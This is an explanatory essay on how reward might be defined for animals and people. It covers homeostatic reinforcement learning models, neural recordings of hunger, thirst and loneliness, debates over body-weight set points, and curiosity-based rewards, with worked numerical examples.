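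Vamplew and colleagues replied that a list of rewards is the general case, because a single reward is just a list with one entry. They also argued that some sensible choices never come first under a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose a person can spend Saturday on a feast alone (10 units of food, 0 of company), at a party without food (0 and 10), or at a modest dinner with a friend (4 and 4). If the weights on food and company add up to 1, the dinner always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights ranks the dinner first.

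This is correct, and a serious problem for anyone who models human reward as a weighted sum. But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Multiplying food by company gives the dinner 16 and the other two 0. The reward for an hour of company then depends on how much the person has eaten that day, so the state has to include that amount.

Their other formal example, a *lexicographic* ordering, cannot be represented by any single number. One objective has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties, so if safety comes first, no amount of ice cream could justify the slightest loss of it. Such preferences violate continuity. People often talk as if they had them, but still accept the risk of crossing a busy road to buy ice cream.

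The more convincing argument for keeping rewards separate is that it helps an agent learn. Suppose an agent has learned only that the cupboard is worth 6 and the tap is worth 4. When it becomes thirsty, these totals are out of date, and it has to try everything again. An agent that had stored food and water separately could apply the new weights immediately. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that observes only its current total has no basis for adapting when the reward changes significantly. Storing rewards separately would also explain why a rat's dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected flavour. This is a reason for a learner to remember what its rewards consisted of, but the reward function could still combine them into one number at each moment.

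They also doubt that a single number would help a modeller much even if it existed. Describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't explain how its rewards work, and wouldn't help anyone build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. A theorem that guarantees a reward function for orderly preferences has the same limitation, because its algorithm needs the preferences as input, and a person's preferences are most of what the modeller was hoping to find out.

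Dulberg and colleagues' simulations compare the two designs most directly. Hamidi and Deacon report that agents made up of several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single combined reward in complex, changing environments. This fits the argument about learning and offers one reason why brains might keep their objectives separate. It is weaker evidence on whether one number could describe what such an agent is after, because judging one design better than the other requires some common measure of success. Vamplew and colleagues themselves mention that splitting one main reward into several related ones can help an artificial agent learn, and in that case there was a single reward to begin with.

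## Homeostasis, or reward as the meeting of a need

If food is worth more to the hungry and water to the thirsty, a written reward function needs a rule for how much more. The best-developed rule comes from the study of *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar, blood saltiness and many other variables within narrow limits. A variable's *set point* is the level to which the body tends to return it. A person with a temperature set point of 37°C shivers at 36°C and sweats at 38°C.

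The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea in 1943. In his theory, a *need* is a departure of the body from its set point, and a *drive* is whatever turns the need into action. Food rewards a hungry rat because it reduces the rat's drive. This *drive-reduction theory* dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, but evidence accumulated against it. Animals eat and drink before they run short of anything. People work for money, which doesn't directly meet any bodily need. Food injected straight into a vein usually fails to reward an animal, even though it meets the need.

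### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's theory so that it could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Their model starts with the internal state H, a list of current levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with its set point h₁*, h₂* and so on. Drive measures how far the whole list lies from the set points:

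D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the exponents n and m. An outcome K, such as a meal, changes some of the levels, and its reward is the fall in drive that results:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that raises drive has a negative reward, so it is a punishment.

Suppose food and water are the only variables, each has a set point of 10, and both exponents are 2. Drive is then the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set points. A meal adds 3 units of food and no water.

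| Condition of the animal | Food and water before | After the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | (4, 8) | (7, 8) | 6.325 | 3.606 | 2.72 |
| Nearly full | (9, 8) | (12, 8) | 2.236 | 2.828 | −0.59 |
| Hungry and very thirsty | (4, 2) | (7, 2) | 10.000 | 8.544 | 1.46 |

The nearly full animal starts one unit short and ends two units over, so it would have done better to skip the meal. Severe thirst nearly halves the meal's value to an equally hungry animal. The shape of the drive function sets an exchange rate between food and water for every state of the body, so nobody has to supply one separately.

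Several earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the size of a meal by how deprived the animal was. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a straight-line approximation to their own rule. It works for small servings but not for large ones. Calculated from the slope of the drive function at (9, 8), the approximation gives the nearly full animal a reward of +1.34 for the meal that leaves it worse off. The difference between the models can be tested, because if reward is a fall in drive, the value of a serving should rise with its size, reach a peak and then decline.

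### What the exponents do

We can see why the exponents matter by holding every need fixed except hunger. Drive is then (xⁿ + S)^(1/m), where x is the shortfall of food and S is what the other needs contribute inside the brackets. This curve rises with x, and a meal of size k is worth the drop in drive when the shortfall goes from x to x − k.

A bigger meal brings the animal closer to its set point, so reward rises with meal size for any positive exponents, as long as the meal doesn't overshoot.

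For reward to rise with deprivation, the curve has to get steeper as x grows. Differentiating it twice gives an expression with the same sign as

(n − 1)S + (n/m − 1)xⁿ

This is always positive when n is greater than both m and 1. For the straight-line distance in the table, n and m both equal 2, so the second term vanishes and hunger makes a meal more valuable only if the animal also has some other need. An animal short of nothing but food gets a reward of 3 from a meal of 3, whether it is 6 or 9 units short. With n = 3 and m = 2, the same meal is worth 9.5 to an animal 6 units short and 12.3 to one 9 units short.

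The same steepening makes the animal risk-averse. The first mouthfuls take it down the steep part of the curve and later ones down the shallow part, so doubling a meal less than doubles its value. In the table's example, the animal at (4, 8) gets a reward of 2.72 from a guaranteed 3 units of food, while a coin toss between 6 units and nothing gives an average reward of 2.16.

An unrelated need reduces the value of a meal when m is greater than 1, because a given change under a root affects the result less when the total under it is larger. If m is 1, the needs add up, and thirst has no effect on the value of food.

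All four properties therefore hold when n > m > 1, the condition in the 2014 paper. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, gave the condition as m > n > 2, which would make a meal worth less the hungrier the animal became, at least if it had no other needs.

Animals behave roughly in these ways. In one standard test, experimenters keep raising the number of lever presses a rat needs to earn each pellet until the rat gives up. Rats hold out longer when the reward is larger or they are hungrier. Thirst makes animals respond less to food, a shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

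The evidence on thirst is weaker than it looks, because eating uses up water. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, note that a few bites of food can trigger thirst. Suppose a meal adds 3 units of food and removes 1 unit of water, and suppose the needs add up (n = 2, m = 1). The meal is then worth 26 to a hungry animal with plenty of water and 10 to an equally hungry animal that is 8 units short of it. Thirst lowers the value of food here even though no root is taken when m = 1. Testing the effect of the root would require two needs that don't interfere with each other in the body, and hunger and sex are probably better candidates than hunger and thirst.

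The link between deprivation and risk is a bolder claim, because the same curvature in the drive function produces both effects and the model can't have one without the other. The link fails in at least one kind of case. Suppose a small bird needs 6 more units of food to survive a cold night. It will die if it takes a certain 3 units and has an even chance of surviving if it takes the coin toss, but the model predicts that it will take the 3 units. A drive function that levelled off near death would fix this, but it would also make food less valuable to an animal as it starved. People also tend to avoid gambles over gains and accept them over losses, and Keramati and Gutkin concede that their drive function does not capture this asymmetry.

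### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The main theorem is that an animal which maximises discounted homeostatic reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. The proof takes only a few lines. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on until the animal reaches its set points. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

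Each drive after D₀ appears twice, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the sum in the last brackets, which is the discounted total of its deviations.

The proof works only if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, so the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and the drive at the end. Suppose two animals start with a drive of 6 and reach 0 in two steps. The first animal's drive falls to 3 on the way, while the second's rises to 9. Without discounting, both get a total reward of 6, because the second animal's extra relief exactly offsets the earlier harm. With γ at 0.9, the first animal gets 5.7 and the second gets 5.1.

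Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount the future. That seems too strong. Discounting is necessary here because they define reward as a *change* in drive. An animal that received a penalty equal to its drive at every moment would have reason to avoid the crisis without discounting, since its penalties would total 3 on the steady route and 9 on the other. So the theorem gives animals a reason to discount only if their rewards are changes in drive. The algebra also doesn't use the formula for D, so it holds for any measure of drive, including one that would ruin the animal's health. The theory's only biological content is the claim that actual drives track what bodies need.

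Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about lethal states, because an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C is likely to die before it can use the lesson. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that knew nothing at first and could move a single internal variable up or down by one unit per step. An agent that started 30 units from its set point never went beyond 40 in a million steps, because random steps tend to double back before they go far, and each time the agent returned to a familiar state, it had already learned that moving outwards from there was punishing. Among 100,000 agents taking 1,500 steps each, the furthest got to 61. If the lethal limit had been at 50, at least one of them would have died, so real animals presumably also need some innate warnings.

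### Warm rats and water through a tube

Hormones give the body a plausible way to tie reward to need. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. The same food pellet could therefore produce a larger teaching signal in a hungry rat than in a full one.

The model's main behavioural test concerns anticipation, which Hull's theory had trouble explaining. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always preceded it with the same cue. The rats' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance.

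Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with simulated agents that could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up because, although it moved them away from their set point for a while, which was a small punishment, it prevented a larger deviation later. The set point never moved, and no need existed when the response began. This answers the objection to Hull, but it shows what is possible more than it proves what rats do, because the modellers gave the agents a ready-made warming response that partly offset the ethanol.

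Learned value similarly explains why money is rewarding, since a banknote reduces no bodily drive but predicts things that do. Whether money also has something like its own set point is a separate question about rewards beyond bodily needs.

The model needed an addition to account for food and water that bypass the mouth. In a 1969 experiment, McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key instead delivered water into the mouths of some animals and through a tube into the stomachs of others. Animals that got water in the mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while and slowed down as their thirst went away. Animals with the tube never switched to the yellow key. Rats likewise learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink but not for milk that goes straight into the stomach.

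Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it estimates the effect of food or water from how it tastes and feels in the mouth. Call the estimate K̂. Reward is then

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body itself changes by the true amount K. Water through a tube gives the mouth nothing to go on, so K̂ is zero and so is the reward. The water still quenches thirst, and indeed McFarland's animals stopped responding after the same total amount whichever way it reached them. Saccharin shows the opposite error. It tastes of calories that it doesn't contain, so K̂ is too high, and animals work for something that meets no need. The theorem about stability then no longer applies, since it assumes that the estimates are right on average.

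But estimates from the mouth can't be the whole explanation. McDougle and colleagues' mice poked their noses into a hole just to activate gut neurons, and mice in another study learned which fluids rehydrated them best. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) count the rehydration result in the theory's favour, as possible evidence of how signals from the mouth and from inside the body work together. The result does fit the theory if the later signals, from inside the body, train the estimate from the mouth. To explain the nose-poking, the theory must also allow that gut signals can be rewarding without any taste. The formula can allow this if K̂ depends on the gut too, but then McFarland's results with tube-fed animals need another explanation. Perhaps the water's effects came too late for the animals to connect them with a peck.

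Rich foods pose a different problem, because people keep eating them when full. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a bonus T to the reward for tasty food, regardless of the body's state. Suppose needs are squared deviations (n = 2, m = 1), the set point is 10, the animal is at 9, and a serving adds 3 units. Eating plain food raises the need from 1 to 4, so the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. With a bonus of 6, the reward for tasty food is +3, so the animal eats it.

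An animal with no bonus and a set point of 11 would also value the serving at +3. So would an animal with the original set point that mistook its own level for 8. With this drive function, a bonus of T has the same effect on the value of a serving of size K as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as underestimating one's level by the same amount. Someone who watches a person accept the third slice of cake can't tell whether the person loves cake, has a high set point or misjudges how full they are. Varying the size of the slices would help to separate a love of cake from the other two, but it couldn't separate a high set point from a constant misjudgement.

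### Prediction and moving set points

Some physiologists think homeostasis is the wrong starting point. *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018) argues that waiting for errors and then correcting them wastes energy, and that animals mostly regulate themselves by predicting what they will need, a process called *allostasis*. A clock in the liver activates it before meals, and another clock activates muscle before exercise. The brain weighs needs against opportunities and dangers, chooses a behaviour, and adjusts the rest of the body to support it.

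Researchers disagree about whether prediction has to move the set points. In one version of allostasis, a cue for cold raises the set point for temperature, and the body warms up because it is now below the new set point. Keramati and Gutkin explain the same warming with a fixed set point and a learned expectation of cold. Yoshida and colleagues accept that a model could let the set point move, but point out that reinforcement learning already takes future rewards into account, so behaviour can appear allostatic even when the set point is constant.

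Keramati and Gutkin propose an experiment to distinguish their theory from the theory of allostasis. In their theory, an animal could learn to take any useful action before a need arises, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it hears a signal that cold is coming. They read allostasis as allowing only reflexes, such as shivering. This reading is hard to reconcile with Sterling's account of allostasis, in which the brain chooses behaviours and learns them from dopamine signals, so a rat that pressed the lever would not refute Sterling.

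Yoshida and colleagues reconcile fever with a fixed temperature set point. In their account, the immune response temporarily drives temperature away from the set point, which helps end the infection and reduces the total deviation in the long run. This account less easily explains why a feverish person feels cold at 38°C and pulls up the blankets. If the target is fixed at 37°C, extra warmth is a punishment, and the person would have to have learned that it helps days later. If the infection has raised the target to 39°C, the blanket is rewarding immediately.

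Some set points probably move, and much anticipation probably happens without that movement. A model can include both, but a moving set point is more work to model because it needs a rule for how it moves. Repeated drug use may also shift set points, which is one theory of addiction.

### Hunger that fades before the meal

Brain recordings raise a harder question about what drive is. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from *AgRP neurons*, cells in the hypothalamus that fire more as an animal goes without food. Activating them makes a full mouse eat voraciously. The natural guess was that these neurons track hunger, so their firing would fall gradually as a meal took effect.

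Instead, when the researchers gave hungry mice a pellet of food, the neurons' activity dropped within seconds. On average, 96% of the drop happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had almost no effect. Peanut butter caused a bigger drop than ordinary food and reduced activity even in mice that weren't hungry. When the researchers took the food away after two minutes, the activity returned, but far more slowly than it had dropped. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, which measured the firing of individual cells, reports the same drop and suggests that it may prompt the animal to stop searching so that it can start eating.

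If the firing of these neurons *is* the drive, the homeostatic theory has a serious problem. Nearly all the reward would come from finding food rather than eating it, and a mouse could satisfy its drive just by looking at food. Chen and colleagues offer one possible solution. Because the relief is temporary, mice could learn that hunger returns unless they eat.

Later experiments by some of the same researchers favour a different answer. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated the neurons before food was available and then stopped. One minute of activation was enough to make mice eat more afterwards, and after 30 to 60 minutes of activation they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. The neurons produce a signal that outlasts their firing, and *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*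 identifies it with NPY, a chemical messenger the neurons release. A mouse can therefore still have a strong drive to eat when its hunger neurons are quiet.

Thirst fits the homeostatic model better. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons in the subfornical organ, a small part of the brain that monitors the blood. In mice deprived of water overnight, the activity of these neurons began to fall at the first lick and had dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity reached its normal level. Their blood had not changed measurably even after five minutes. Silencing the neurons stopped thirsty mice from drinking at all.

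Neither the sight of water nor licking an empty bottle affected these cells. Salty water quietened them at first, just as fresh water did, but the effect reversed after about a minute, possibly because a sensor in the gullet or stomach had detected the salt. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quietened them, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Eating activated them before it made the blood saltier.

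This looks very much like K̂. The brain uses signals from the mouth to estimate how much a drink will reduce the need, subtracts that amount in advance, and corrects the estimate when better information arrives from the gut. The body also adjusts before the blood changes. Yang and colleagues describe two circuits that change the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, as soon as an animal eats or drinks.

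The "internal state" in the formula must therefore include the brain's estimate of the body's state. More water is worth little to a mouse that has just finished drinking, even though any blood test would still show dehydration. Applying the formula to a person would require knowing what their brain currently estimates about their body, including any wrong estimates, so measuring blood sugar and hydration every minute wouldn't be enough.

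### Whether body weight has a set point

Body temperature and the saltiness of blood have fairly clear set points. Whether body weight has one is disputed, and the answer matters for any theory of why food is rewarding. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* traces the idea of a set point for body weight to Kennedy, who suggested that fat tissue sends the brain a signal and that the brain regulates body fat toward a certain level. The discovery in the 1990s of leptin, a hormone that fat releases, made the idea popular.

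The strongest evidence comes from overfeeding. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* reports that animals given extra calories through a stomach tube voluntarily eat less, and stop eating altogether if the extra calories are high enough. After the overfeeding ends, they continue to eat little until their weight returns to its original level. Two rhesus monkeys refused all food for up to 35 days.

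The same review also cites the stability of human weight. People often gain about 10 kg in midlife while eating tons of food, which means they eat only roughly 0.2% more than they burn. This is much weaker evidence, because weight can be stable without a target. Suppose that each extra kilogram of body weight burns 20 more kilocalories a day. Someone who starts eating 100 more kilocalories a day will gain 5 kg and then stop, because they will then burn as much as they eat. This stable weight is called a *settling point*. It resembles the level of a lake, which has no target but stays steady when as much water flows out as in.

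Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, prefer settling points to set points because a fixed biological target is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity. A defender of set points can reply that the target has risen, and *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* cites evidence that chronic overeating can shift it upwards. That may be true, but a target that moves to wherever the weight has been for a while predicts very little. *For Weight Loss* reports that new drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 suppress appetite and appear to blunt the body's resistance to losing weight. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the drugs could work by lowering a target or just by changing one of the inputs that determine where weight settles.

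Keramati and Gutkin argue that the dispute makes no difference to their model, since a theorist can describe a system with a settling point by an energy function that is lowest where the system settles, and call that function the drive. This is often mathematically possible, but it makes the word "drive" meaningless. One could write such a function for the lake, which finds nothing rewarding. The function would also change whenever food became cheaper or work less strenuous, whereas Butlin's definition requires the reward function to be innate. It is more useful to ask whether an animal pushed away from its usual weight finds food more rewarding when it is below that weight, and less rewarding when it is above, until it returns. The evidence from the monkeys suggests that it does, at least when it is pushed far above its usual weight.

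*The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* describes a compromise proposed by the biologist John Speakman. In his model, the body strongly resists weight changes beyond a lower and an upper limit, but weight drifts fairly freely between them because moderate differences had little effect on our ancestors' survival and reproduction. How the body enforces the upper limit is unknown. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* finds no consensus on the three models and adds that biological control is unlikely to be visible in rich societies, where food and culture can override it.

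Speakman's proposal fits easily into the homeostatic formula if deviation is defined as zero between the limits and as the distance to the nearest limit outside them. The theorem still holds, since it works for any measure of drive. But between the limits the drive is constant, so a meal's effect on weight brings no reward or punishment. Short-term hunger, taste, habit, price and company still affect eating there.

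## Rewards beyond bodily needs

Most of what people pursue has no level that a blood test could measure. The homeostatic model can still apply to a reward if people want it more after going without, want it less after having some, and eventually have enough. Among rewards that aren't physical needs, the company of other people fits this description best.

### Company

*Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* uses the term *social homeostasis* for how individuals regulate the amount and quality of their contact with others. The most detailed evidence comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. Mice of all six strains spent more time interacting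 than mice that had never been separated. The effect grew with the length of isolation and levelled off after the fifth day. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

The researchers then found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. The isolation neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when its companion returned. The reunion neurons did the reverse. Activating the isolation neurons with light made mice seek contact even when they already had company, and mice avoided the chamber where this happened, so the activity is presumably unpleasant. Activating these neurons before a reunion made the mice interact more afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. The hunger neurons described in the previous section also create a drive that outlasts their firing. Activating the reunion neurons made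 isolated mice interact less, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened.

For these mice, the need for company depends largely on touch. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters, sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been entirely alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with other mice. The soft cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons. Like saccharin in place of food, it seems to supply the signal of company without the company itself. However, a second strain of mice showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice.

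Human loneliness is harder to study, because people can feel lonely in a crowd and contented alone. Tomova and colleagues at MIT (2020) had 40 sociable adults spend ten hours by themselves, without social media, email or fiction. On another day the same people went ten hours without food. After each session they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers. Isolation made 36 of the 40 feel lonelier. On a scale of 0 to 100, their craving averaged 66 for company after isolation and 80 for food after fasting. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* found that fasting affected hunger almost twice as much as isolation affected loneliness, a bigger gap than in the MIT study.

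The scans provide only modest evidence that the two cravings are alike. In the part of the midbrain that holds most of the dopamine neurons, food pictures produced a stronger response after fasting than after isolation. Pictures of people together produced about the same response on both days. Their response was stronger after isolation only when the researchers looked at the spots that had responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task. The researchers also trained a program to distinguish food pictures from flower pictures using the midbrain activity of hungry participants. When tested on pictures of people together and flowers, its accuracy was 54.2% for isolated participants, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy on an ordinary day was 53.4%, which was not significantly lower.

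If the drive formula's outer exponent m is greater than 1, an unmet need for company should also make food less rewarding. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight, and that activating the isolation neurons' connections to a feeding centre made mice eat less. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports instead that mice ate more after a short isolation. In Tomova's experiment, the midbrain responded less to food pictures after isolation than on an ordinary day. But the participants had eaten their fill on the day of isolation, and nobody controlled what they ate on the ordinary day, so they may just have been less hungry after isolation.

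Long-term loneliness does not fit the comparison with hunger well. Participants who were lonelier in everyday life craved company less after ten hours alone, and their midbrains responded less to pictures of it. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* likewise describes dampened activity in brain regions involved in motivation. Perhaps the set point for company falls when someone is alone for years. Tomova also raises the possibility that people whose reward systems respond weakly to everything are more likely to become lonely. Consistent with this, the lonelier participants also responded less to food.

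A modeller would also need a unit for social contact. Water can be measured in millilitres, but it is unclear how many minutes with a close friend equal an evening at a crowded party. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a summary from a US government health institute, says that a vital next question is how much contact, and what kind, satisfies people.

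Wanting company is also different from caring how other people are doing. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that could either eat food or pass it to a partner who had no other way to get any. An agent that regulated only its own energy almost never shared. Letting it see that its partner was hungry made no difference. It shared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

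D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In this simulation, hunger raises an agent's drive by about 2.94. A hungry agent therefore gets a reward of 2.94 from eating and 1.47 from feeding a hungry partner, so it eats first. Once full, it gets no immediate reward from eating again but still gets 1.47 from sharing, at a one-in-ten risk of becoming hungry itself. The homeostatic formula can include concern for others, but the modeller has to add it, because regulating one's own body doesn't produce it.

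### Money and other goals

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn set points for things like financial stability, physical health and moral worth, and that progress towards these is rewarding in the same way as relief from thirst. Their example is a school student who decides to become a lawyer. Getting into law school brings the student closer to the target, and so does studying for the exams that law school requires, so the studying can be rewarding years before the student earns any money as a lawyer. The student also doesn't need to work out the total lifetime reward of every possible career, which would be impossible.

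*A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2019) tested part of this idea with a virtual zoo. On each turn, people in a brain scanner chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. A zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units, and a seventh elephant would add nothing unless the zoo also had at least 7 lions.

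People gave about equal weight to the imbalance in their zoo and to the sizes of the offers, and they planned only a short way ahead. The rostral anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the imbalance. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which supposedly represents value in a common currency, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance rather than how much the person received. The striatum registered outcomes regardless of balance.

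This is good evidence that brains can keep track of two goals at once. It is much weaker evidence for learned set points, because the experimenters paid people to keep the animals in balance, and because more of both animals was always better. Suppose a person did have a target of G lions and G elephants, and felt a drive equal to the larger of the two shortfalls. With L lions and E elephants, the drive would be

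D = max(G − L, G − E) = G − min(L, E)

The reward for a choice would then be the rise in min(L, E), which is what the experimenters paid for. G has no effect as long as the zoo is smaller than the target, so the results fit a target of fifty animals, a thousand, or no target.

Juechems and Summerfield admit that a set point for wealth sounds odd, since getting rich doesn't always reduce the desire to get richer. To support the idea, they cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Most later evidence suggests otherwise. The economist Henry Farber studied records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work longer when they could earn more. Even a driver with a daily target doesn't have a set point for wealth, because the next morning the driver is richer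 and still sets out to earn the same amount again.

Defining reward as progress towards a goal is also circular. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people adopt goals because they expect reward from them. If the reward is progress towards the goal, it can't explain why anyone has that goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are means to more basic ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they concede that they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

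Until someone does know, the theory can fit almost any behaviour. It can explain a miser's hoarding by a high set point for money and a monk's poverty by a low one. To make predictions, a modeller would have to measure the set point before seeing the choices it is supposed to explain. Learned set points also fall outside Butlin's definition of the reward function, which covers only innate dispositions. The innate part would be the rule by which people acquire set points, which nobody has specified.

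### Rewards that meet no need

Animals also work for things that don't reduce any bodily drive. Saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, is the mildest case. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats kept drinking it day after day. Keramati and Gutkin can say that the brain mistakes sweetness for calories, but experience should correct an ordinary mistake. Either the brain can't learn from this error, or sweetness is rewarding in itself. In both cases a model would need something like Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food.

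In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to receive a brief current. Some pressed it hundreds of times an hour, and in later experiments some rats continued for a day or more, until they were exhausted. Pressing the lever brought them no food or water. This refutes the claim that reward is the same thing as a fall in bodily drive. It is weaker evidence against the claim that falls in drive normally cause reward, because the current may have triggered the reward signal directly, bypassing whatever compares the body's state with its set points. If so, we would expect the rats to keep pressing, because the current didn't meet any bodily need.

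Novelty is harder to explain away as a reward, because it doesn't involve altering the animal's brain or deceiving its sense of taste. In 1953 Robert Butler put monkeys in a closed box with two doors of different colours. They learned which door to push when the only reward was a thirty-second look at the laboratory outside. Even insects seem to do some things for their own sake. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes bumblebees that roll small balls around without getting anything for it.

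According to Asterisk's essay, play and exploration are rewarding because they teach skills useful later. This plausibly explains why evolution made them rewarding, but a kitten chasing string has no information about its future as a hunter. A model of its reward function needs a rule that the kitten's brain could apply at the time.

### Curiosity and learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Belikov credits with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity, proposed such rules in the early 1990s. One simple rule rewards an agent whenever its predictions are wrong, so that it seeks out things it doesn't understand. The trouble is that an agent following this rule can become stuck in front of a television showing static, which is impossible to predict. Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the *improvement* in the agent's predictions:

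r = (earlier error) − (later error)

Suppose an agent can choose between static, a tune it knows by heart and a new puzzle, and tries each of them four times.

| Activity | Prediction error on each try | Reward for progress after each repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Familiar tune | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| New puzzle | 8, 5, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction errors would choose to watch static over solving a puzzle, because static stays unpredictable. If the agent is rewarded for improving its predictions instead, it chooses the puzzle until it has nothing more to learn from it. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues gave this second kind of reward to a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot concentrated on one type of activity until its predictions stopped improving, then moved on to another. Over time it progressed from simple activities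 to more complicated ones without anyone programming the order.

The formula looks just like homeostatic reward, with prediction error in place of drive, but the two rewards add up differently. In the homeostatic model, becoming hungry is punished. If a person's drive rises from 2 to 8 and a meal brings it back to 2, the rewards are −6 and +6, which cancel out if we ignore discounting. Someone who takes up a puzzle with an error of 8 and reduces it to 2 gains 6, with no earlier penalty for not knowing the answer. A curious agent can therefore gain reward by looking for things it doesn't know, whereas a homeostatic agent gains nothing by making itself hungry and then eating. If curiosity were a need for information with a set point of zero error, opening a detective novel would be punished, and the ideal life would be in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected ever happened.

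The phrase "need for information" explains something only if it predicts more than the fact that people seek information. For example, people who go without information should want it more. In 1961 the psychologist Austin Jones and colleagues shut people in a dark, quiet room for hours and let them press buttons to see flashes of light. The less predictable the sequence of flashes, the more people pressed for it. Jones concluded that a lack of information acts as a drive, like hunger. This supports the idea of a need, but it is hard to reconcile with the learning-progress theory, since a random sequence has no pattern to learn. Perhaps people kept pressing because they hoped to find one.

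Some intrinsic rewards might not fade. Belikov also discusses *empowerment*, a reward for how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next, measured in bits. An agent in the middle of a grid, with four moves that lead to four different squares, has 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner it has less, because two of the moves run into walls and leave it in the same place. An agent rewarded for empowerment can settle in a small area with plenty of options and collect the same reward for ever. Toddlers get bored of flicking a light switch even though each flick gives them a little control, which fits a reward for learning progress better. Play may well involve both kinds of reward, and a modeller would have to find out how much of each.

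### Whether having enough prevents extremes

If all rewards were like thirst, it would be easy to explain why most people don't pursue one thing to extremes. An animal that got a fixed reward for every mouthful would keep eating until the food ran out or it harmed itself. With a homeostatic drive, the reward for eating shrinks as the animal eats, until another need is more pressing and it does something else. This could be why people divide their time between meals, work, sleep and friends, and why hardly anyone drinks dangerous amounts of water.

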